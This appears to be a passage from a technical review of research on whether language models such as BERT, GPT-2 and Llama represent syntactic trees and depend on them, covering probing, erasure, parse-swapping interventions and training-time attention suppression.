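| Predicted change, "what" to "him"/"he" | baseline | larger | largest |
| Predicted change, "him"/"he" to "eat"/"ate" | baseline | larger | smaller |

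The last row needs an extra assumption, since phases constrain how sentences are built and imply nothing about vectors. Chen and Chin assume that words inside the same completed phase have vectors that lie closer together. In the "expect" question, the edge of a phase separates "him" from "eat". In the "think" question, an edge also separates "he" from "ate", but both words are inside a further phase, the finite clause. Chen and Chin argue that the shared phase pulls the words together more than the edge pushes them apart. Phase theory does not specify which effect is stronger, so it could have explained the opposite result almost as easily.

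They tested 1,000 sets of three questions on 13 models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They counted the layers in which each effect was significant, to avoid picking whichever layer fit best. "He" and "ate" were closer than the baseline in a majority of layers in all 13 models, from 18 of 28 layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B to 38 of 40 in Qwen3-14B. "Him" and "eat" in the "expect" question were farther apart than the baseline, again in a majority of layers in every model. Both effects are modest, typically 0.1 to 0.3 on distances of 2 to 3. "What" was farthest from the embedded subject in the "think" question in every model. The predicted increase in that distance in the "expect" question was weaker, and was near zero or slightly negative in three models.

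Because probes are sensitive to linear distance, the extra "to" could explain why "him" and "eat" are farther apart. It could not explain why "he" and "ate" are closer than "him" and "eat" in the "see" question, since both pairs are adjacent. Chen and Chin therefore base their argument on the change of sign. To check whether it came from the meaning of the main verbs, they used "expect" with both kinds of clause. The distance was still larger in "What did she expect him to eat?" than in "What did she expect he ate?" in all 13 models, but the extra "to" can explain that difference. In four of the models, the distance in "expect he ate" was slightly larger than the baseline, so the change of sign disappeared.

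The claim that the UD distances stay the same is also open to question. Chen and Chin checked it with an automatic parser, which usually treats "him" as the subject of "eat". They mention another analysis in a footnote, in which "him" is the object of "expect" and so is two edges from "eat". "He" in the "think" question is one edge from "ate" on any analysis. If the annotators of the training treebank treated "him" as an object after "see" and "expect", the probes would place "he" and "ate" closer together than "him" and "eat" simply because they had learned the annotated distances. This could explain the result for that pair of words but not the result for "what" and the subject. The same annotation would put those two closer together in the "think" question than in the others, but they were farther apart in the models.

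### Swapping the main verb

Chen and Chin used a patching test to control for differences in wording. They ran a model on one question, replaced the vector at its main verb with the vector from another question, and measured the probe distances in later layers. For example, they put the vector for "think" into the question with "expect him to eat". The words in the question stay the same, so neither "to" nor the form of "eat" can cause a change. If the probe distances follow phases, this swap should move "what" away from "him" and bring "him" and "eat" closer together. The reverse swap should have the opposite effects.

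All four predicted shifts occurred in 8 of the 13 models, and at least one direction of the swap worked as predicted in 11. The shifts were typically between 0.2 and 0.6. Swapping in another verb of the same class produced smaller changes with no consistent sign. In Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, "what" moved the wrong way in both directions of the swap. In three other models, "him" and "eat" moved apart when they should have moved together. For each pair, Chen and Chin took the largest significant shift from the three layers around the one where that pair's original effect was strongest. This method favours the hypothesis more than their count over all layers did.

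The opposite shifts are good evidence that the main verb changes how the model represents the clause after it, and that the change is more specific than a general increase in distance. But under any theory of English syntax, "think" takes a finite clause and "expect" can take an infinitive. A model could produce the same shifts by passing on only the information that a finite clause follows, without representing phases. Chen and Chin call phases one account consistent with their results, and leave open whether the model's predictions depend on the structure.

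The choice of formalism affects which tree a probe finds much more than whether it finds one. UD and SUD agree on most relations, and the gap between them is only 3 or 4 points, whereas a trained network scores about 20 points higher than one with random weights. The probing results therefore support a claim that most theories share, that words with a close syntactic relation tend to lie close together after a linear map. They do not favour dependency grammar over its rivals, because dependency annotations are used both to train and to score the probe. Chen and Chin's method relies less on the annotations because it looks for regular departures from the UD trees, but a probe's own biases towards neighbouring words and particular heads also produce regular departures. A direct comparison would train one probe on Minimalist trees and another on UD trees for the same sentences, and would control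 for tree height.

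## Whether predictions depend on the trees that probes find

A probe can recover much of a dependency tree from a network's word vectors even if the later layers don't use that tree. To test whether they use it, researchers have changed the syntactic information in the vectors, or interfered with it during training, and measured the effect on the network's predictions. Most of this work concerns BERT and GPT-2.

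### Erasing grammatical labels from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, reasoned that if BERT uses a property to predict words, removing that property should make its predictions worse. They tested six word labels: the type of dependency linking the word to its head, its coarse and fine parts of speech, whether it belongs to a name, and whether it begins or ends a phrase. The dependency types and phrase boundaries describe parts of a tree, but none of the six labels describes a whole tree.

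They erased each property with the procedure that Lasri and colleagues later applied to grammatical number. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property, removed the directions it used from BERT's vectors, and repeated this with a new classifier. They stopped when the classifier scored at most one point above always guessing the most common label. Each round removes one direction per label, so erasing the 41 dependency types took 18 rounds and removed 738 of the 768 dimensions. They then gave the reduced vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer.

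Removing that many directions would hurt BERT whatever they represented, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. As a second control, they restored the correct label by attaching 32 extra numbers to each vector, then retrained the prediction layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing label can account for the damage.

BERT's word accuracy was 94% before any removal. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

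| Property | Guessing the commonest label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency type | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Name | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
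| Phrase start | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Phrase end | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

BERT's word predictions clearly depend on parts of speech. A probe identifies phrase boundaries about 25 percentage points more accurately than guessing, but removing them slightly improves the predictions, so BERT does not rely on them to predict words, at least in the last layer. The result for dependency types is hard to interpret, because removing them means removing 738 directions, and removing 738 random directions harms the predictions nearly as much.

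In these tests BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy started at 57%. Erasing the coarse part of speech lowered it to 33%, while erasing random directions lowered it only to 55%. The drop from erasing part of speech was largest for small grammatical words. Accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In one case BERT replaced "and" with "rotate". Erasing dependency types and erasing random directions both left accuracy at 4.7%, because by then the procedure had removed everything.

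Elazar and colleagues conclude that how well a probe can decode a property does not indicate how much the model uses it. Across the six properties, they report a rank correlation of 0.085 (p = 0.871) between probe accuracy and importance for word prediction. This result depends on how probe performance is measured. Raw accuracy ranks names first, although always guessing the most common label already scores 86% there. Ranking the properties by the probe's gain over guessing gives a correlation of about 0.77 with the loss in word accuracy. Six properties are too few to establish either correlation. Phrase boundaries are better evidence for the conclusion, since they are a clear case of information that a probe finds but the prediction layer does not use.

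When Elazar and colleagues erased phrase boundaries from earlier layers in the setting with hidden words, accuracy fell most around layers 5 to 7, though only slightly. BERT may use the boundaries in those layers but not at the end. The procedure removes only what a linear classifier can find, and later layers sometimes recovered an erased property.

### Swapping one parse for another

Erasing all syntactic information damages a network in many ways at once, so it is an imprecise test of whether predictions depend on trees. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, instead replaced one tree with another. They used ambiguous sentences, for which two trees are valid and should lead to different predictions.

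| Model | Sentence | Number of sentences | What the two parses predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked-word BERT | The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling | 243 | "were" / "was" |
| Masked-word BERT | When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran | 60 | "immediately" / "she" |
| Question-answering BERT | The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge. Who was desperate? | 192 | women and men / men only |
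| Question-answering BERT | The woman saw the boy with the telescope. Who had the telescope? | 144 | the woman / the boy |

With "were" in the first sentence, "the boy and the dog" is a single phrase, and in a standard dependency analysis "dog" is one edge from "boy" and two from "falling". With "was", the woman saw only the boy and the dog has its own clause, so "dog" is one edge from "falling" and three from "boy". A probe that predicts tree distances therefore has different targets for the two parses.

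Tucker and colleagues first trained four kinds of probe on ordinary annotated sentences, with a separate probe of each kind for each layer. Two were Hewitt and Manning's linear probes for distance and depth, and the other two predicted distance with two- and three-layer networks, which can also find nonlinear patterns. The researchers then froze a probe and adjusted the word vectors by gradient descent until the probe's output matched the parse they wanted. They then ran BERT's remaining layers on the altered vectors.

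Unlike DAS, this search never has access to BERT's predictions, so a shift in the predicted verb can't come from training on the output.

Masked-word BERT's predictions shifted as grammar would suggest. With the three-layer distance probe, the parse that joins the boy and the dog raised the probability of plural verbs in layers 6 to 14, among others. Plural verbs were more probable after this parse than after the other parse in layers 4 to 21. For the sentences about the vet, the parse that calls for an adverb made adverbs more probable than the other parse did in layers 5 to 19, and more probable than in the unaltered sentence in layers 4 to 13. All these differences are significant at p < 0.01. Tucker and colleagues plot the size of the shifts but give no summary number, so it is clearer which layers show the effect than how strong it is.

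The three-layer probe changed the predictions more than the linear one, and the depth probe had no consistent effect. The researchers take the first result as a warning against the usual preference for simple probes. But a more complex probe can also pick up more than structure. In ordinary text, two nouns joined by "and" often take a plural verb, so a flexible probe could learn to use signs of plurality to detect that the nouns are joined. Moving the vectors towards "joined" would then also move them towards "plural", and the predicted verb would change even if the prediction did not depend on a tree. This objection applies less to the sentences about the vet, because their two parses differ in the category of the missing word and not in number.

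The question-answering model, a BERT further trained on questions about short passages, did not respond in this way. Its answers depended more on the layer where the researchers inserted the altered vectors than on the parse. The probes recovered trees from this model as successfully as from the other one, and the altered vectors gave the intended trees when the researchers read them out. Tucker and colleagues cautiously suggested that the model might not use syntax.

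### Two copies of the same information

A year later, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) revised that conclusion in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* They argue that a network may store the same syntactic information twice. Suppose the first half of a vector and the second half each encode the whole tree. A probe needs only one copy and might use the second, while the network's later layers use the first. Gradient descent through the probe would then alter only the second copy. The parse decoded by the probe would change but the network's answer would not, even though the network does use syntax.

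They estimated how much information the vectors contain about a word's depth in the tree, measured in nats (units based on natural logarithms). In the question-answering model, the two halves of the vector contained 2.7 and 2.8 nats, and the whole vector contained 2.8. If the halves had held separate information, the whole would have contained about 5.5. The masked-word model showed the same pattern, with 2.2 and 2.6 nats in the halves and 2.7 in the whole.

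They addressed this by hiding a random part of each vector from the probe at every training step, a technique called dropout. The probe then cannot rely on any one number and learns to read all the copies, so gradient descent changes all of them.

With the dropout probes, the question-answering model's answers changed with the parse. The effect was largest for sentences such as "I saw the men and the women were tall", and smaller for relative clauses and for sentences like the one about the telescope. Depth probes had failed in masked-word BERT, but with dropout they worked. The dropout probes parsed sentences less accurately than the standard ones, but interventions with them changed the network's output more, so the probe with the best parsing score was not the best tool for finding out what the network uses.

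Besides adding dropout, the second study used a smaller BERT and trained its probes for up to 100 passes through the data instead of 30. With the longer training, even a standard distance probe had a small effect on the answers. But within the second study, any amount of dropout gave larger effects than none, so the comparison supports the researchers' explanation.

Tucker and colleagues also put the correct parse into the question-answering model for 288 difficult prompts, such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?" This improved its answers. The later layers can evidently use a supplied tree, but this doesn't show that the model normally works one out and uses it.

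In two other BERT models, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, no intervention shifted predictions by more than 1 percentage point. One of them scored 99% on sentences such as "The doctor near the actor danced", which does not imply that the actor danced. It therefore distinguishes the two nouns somehow, but it may do so without the information that the probes find, or by using a copy of that information that the probes still missed.

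### The half-built tree in GPT-2

Because GPT-2 reads only the words to the left, a tree that it used for prediction would have to be incomplete. Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, described such trees with the help of a stack, a list on which a parser works only at the end. The parser has three possible actions: generate the next word and put it on the stack, make the last item the head of the one before it, or make the earlier item the head of the last. For "the dog barked" it proceeds as follows:

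1. It generates "the" and "dog".
2. It makes "dog" the head of "the", and only "dog" stays on the stack.
3. It generates "barked" and makes it the head of "dog".
4. It attaches "barked" to the root, and the tree is complete.

The actions up to any word define the partial tree at that word. The researchers trained three probes to predict these actions from GPT-2's vectors. Each probe is based on different assumptions about how GPT-2 stores the tree.

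The geometric probe assumes that distances between vectors match distances in the tree, as in the structural probe. It takes the last two words on the stack, measures the distance *d* between them, and gives a probability to generating another word:

P(generate) = σ((d − τ) / β)

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, τ is a threshold and β sets how sharply the probability changes around τ. With τ = 1.5 and β = 0.25, the probe has a 0.12 probability of waiting for more words when two words are at distance 1, so it will probably link them now. At distance 3, the probability of waiting is above 0.99. When the probe links two words, it tends to choose the one with the smaller predicted depth as the head.

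The second probe also looks at the last two words on the stack, but passes their vectors to a small neural network that can use any relation between them. The third has no stack, and instead reads the sequence of earlier actions and attends to all the earlier words.

The stackless probe gave the highest probabilities to the correct actions when it had the correct history. But when each probe had to parse whole sentences from its own earlier choices, the second probe, which uses a stack and a small network, linked more words to the right heads. The stack helps by narrowing each decision to the two words it concerns, and the network helps by letting the decision depend on more than distance and depth. Eisape and colleagues infer that the best current account of parsing in such models may be stack-based without a fixed geometry.

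That inference goes further than the result. The stack is part of the researchers' parsing program, which keeps track of unfinished phrases and passes the right pair of words to the probe. Accurate parsing shows that GPT-2's vectors for two words usually reveal whether and how the words are linked, but not that GPT-2 itself keeps a list of unfinished phrases.

Steering, which means altering a model's internal vectors, is a better test. In "Even though the band left the party", the party could be what the band left, or the subject of a new clause, as in "the party went on". GPT-2 assigns "went on" a higher surprisal when the verb is "left" than when it is "performed", which cannot take "the party" as its object. Eisape and colleagues used gradient descent to move GPT-2's vectors towards the partial tree for one reading or the other, then measured the surprisal of each kind of continuation.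 They used versions of the probes trained with dropout, because these gave larger effects.

Only the second probe steered GPT-2 as predicted, and it did so in both the smallest and the largest versions of the model. The effect was strongest at layer 2 of the smallest version, where continuations such as "went on" became about 8 times as probable. The researchers equate this with a change of 3 nats, but 3 nats is a factor of about 20, and a factor of 8 is 3 bits. They describe the effects as small in absolute terms. For example, an eightfold increase would raise a probability of 0.001 to only 0.008.

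The study also included continuations that fit both readings and continuations that fit neither. The steering had less interpretable effects on these, so it was not perfectly specific. Still, Eisape and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy on parser actions did not guarantee successful steering. The stackless probe was the most accurate by that measure, but altering vectors through it did not move GPT-2's predictions in the expected way. The geometric probe failed too, although distance probes had steered BERT.

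### Blocking syntactic attention during training

The interventions described so far all alter a trained network. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) point out that such a network may not recover from losing a component, even if it could have learned without it. They therefore intervened during training, and they targeted attention instead of word vectors. In a trained BERT, some attention heads specialise in particular dependencies, such as the one between a verb and its object. The researchers call this syntactic attention structure, and they measured it by building a tree from the best heads and comparing it with annotated trees.

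In each of three training runs, the match with the annotated trees rose steeply within a brief window. Accuracy on BLiMP's minimal pairs rose shortly afterwards. That order fits the idea that the attention structure makes grammatical ability possible, but two things can follow one another without any such link. To test it, Chen and colleagues added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

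L = L<sub>words</sub> + λ Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> γ(i, j)

L<sub>words</sub> is BERT's usual error in predicting hidden words. The sum covers every word *i* and each word *j* that depends on it, and γ(i, j) is the largest attention weight between the two. If the largest weight between "nests" and "ugly" in "ugly nests" is 0.6, that pair adds 0.6λ to the loss. A positive λ therefore penalises attention along the edges of the tree, and a negative λ rewards it.

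The table gives the results after 100,000 training steps, averaged over three runs. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks.

| Training | Word-prediction loss (lower is better) | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Syntactic attention rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Syntactic attention penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

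Suppressing syntactic attention lowered the BLiMP score by 7 points. The suppressed network was also worse at predicting words, so the drop could reflect general damage. The second row makes that less likely, because the network with rewarded attention predicted words much worse still but kept its full BLiMP score. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for grammatical abilities. That is too strong, because the suppressed network still chooses the right sentence 67% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They also acknowledge that the network eventually develops other ways to represent some of what it lost.

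It is less certain that the tree itself mattered. Words that depend on one another tend to be close together and related in meaning, so the penalty also discourages attention to the most informative nearby words. Penalising attention to equally close words with no dependency between them would distinguish between the two explanations.

Rewarding syntactic attention did not improve grammar either. BLiMP scores stayed the same and everything else got worse. Results were best when Chen and colleagues blocked syntactic attention briefly at the start of training. They explain this as competition between syntactic attention and another strategy, which the network adopted at about step 6,000 when they blocked the first. The other strategy apparently treats the context more like an unordered set of words, and a short delay let the network benefit from both. The advantage over ordinary training faded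 in longer runs. When the researchers lifted the block much later, the sudden rise in syntactic attention never came, and results were worst when they lifted it while the network was adopting the other strategy.

### Thirty-two models on the same minimal pairs

If networks rely on the trees that probes find, one might expect networks with clearer trees to be better at grammar. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this on 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, including the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and Gemma families and several relatives of BERT. They trained three syntactic probes on each model: the structural probe, a version of it that can only rotate the vectors and rescale each dimension, and a probe that predicts which word is each word's head. They applied the probes to the grammatical sentences of BLiMP and checked whether models with better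 trees also preferred the grammatical sentence in each pair more often.

Better probing scores would also go with better grammar if some models simply had richer vectors. To control for this, the researchers trained a probe to predict a non-syntactic property, the distance between two words' GloVe vectors, which ignore context. They used only pairs of words with the same part of speech.

None of the syntactic probes significantly predicted accuracy over the whole benchmark. The structural probe came closest (p = 0.117), explaining about 5% of the variation between models after adjustment, while the head-word probe explained none (p = 0.998). Among BLiMP's 13 categories, probe results were significantly related to accuracy only for anaphor agreement. In that category, the structural probe explained 27% of the variation and its rotating variant 36%, but the head-word probe showed no relation.

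Agarwal and colleagues do not trust this exception. The control probe, which has no information about sentence structure, explained 30% of the variation in a different category, irregular word forms. An unrelated probe can therefore correlate with a grammatical test across 32 models, and two positive results among so many comparisons may be due to chance. It is also hard to see why trees should matter for anaphors but not for subject-verb agreement or filler-gap dependencies, which showed no such relation.

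They also checked, sentence by sentence, whether a model preferred the grammatical sentence in the same cases where the probe found the edge that should matter. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", that is the edge between "prints" and "aggravate". In three of four difficult tests, the two results matched only 40% to 60% of the time in most models. This measure is not very informative when a model is either very good or very bad at the task. If a model gets 95% of the pairs right and the probe finds half of the edges, the match has to lie between 45% and 55%, however closely the two results are related.

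Another analysis by Agarwal and colleagues avoids this problem. For each of BLiMP's 67 tests, they compared the probe's scores on sentences that a model got right with its scores on those it got wrong. For only 8 of the tests, at least five models had significantly better trees for the sentences they got right.

### A causal effect without a correlation

The null result need not contradict the interventions, because the two kinds of study measure different things. An intervention changes one representation within a single network and records the effect. The regression compares networks that differ in training text, size and architecture all at once. All 32 models could rely on trees but store them in formats that are easier or harder for a linear probe to read. Their probing scores would then vary with the format, while their BLiMP scores would vary with everything else that makes one model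 better than another.

Across BERT runs that differed only in their random starting weights, Chen and colleagues found that the amount of syntactic attention did not correlate with grammatical ability, yet suppressing it lowered grammatical accuracy. A threshold would explain both findings. Chen and colleagues suggest that a network needs only a certain amount of syntactic attention, because in runs where training rewarded it, grammatical ability rose sharply before syntactic attention had stopped rising. If every ordinary run reaches that amount, the remaining differences in syntactic attention would not affect grammatical ability.

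The null result is also weaker for the benchmark as a whole than for particular constructions. For the structural probe on all of BLiMP, the figures correspond to a correlation of about 0.28. With 32 models, the plausible range is about −0.1 to 0.6, so there could easily be a moderate positive relation. For subject-verb agreement, the correlation is about −0.2, with a plausible range of −0.5 to 0.2. This rules out a strong positive relation in the construction where the tree is most obviously relevant.

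That last result is easier to reconcile with the interventions if trees have a limited role. The interventions on parses used ambiguous sentences, in which only the parse determines the choice between "was" and "were". In most of BLiMP's agreement sentences, a network can find the subject's number through the attention heads and number directions that other researchers have traced, without using a representation of the whole sentence. Masked-word BERT could therefore depend on a tree for its guess about the boy and the dog, while accuracy on ordinary agreement varied between models for other reasons.

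The null result weakens the case for inferring a model's grammatical ability from its probing score, but it leaves open whether the trees have a causal role. Agarwal and colleagues did not intervene on any model because they found no correlation to explain. Chen and colleagues' experiment shows why an intervention is still worthwhile without a correlation. A direct test would take the minimal pairs that a model gets wrong and whose critical edge the probe misses, alter the vectors until the probe finds the edge, and check whether the model now prefers the grammatical sentence. The experiment with 288 prompts did something similar for question answering in one small BERT.
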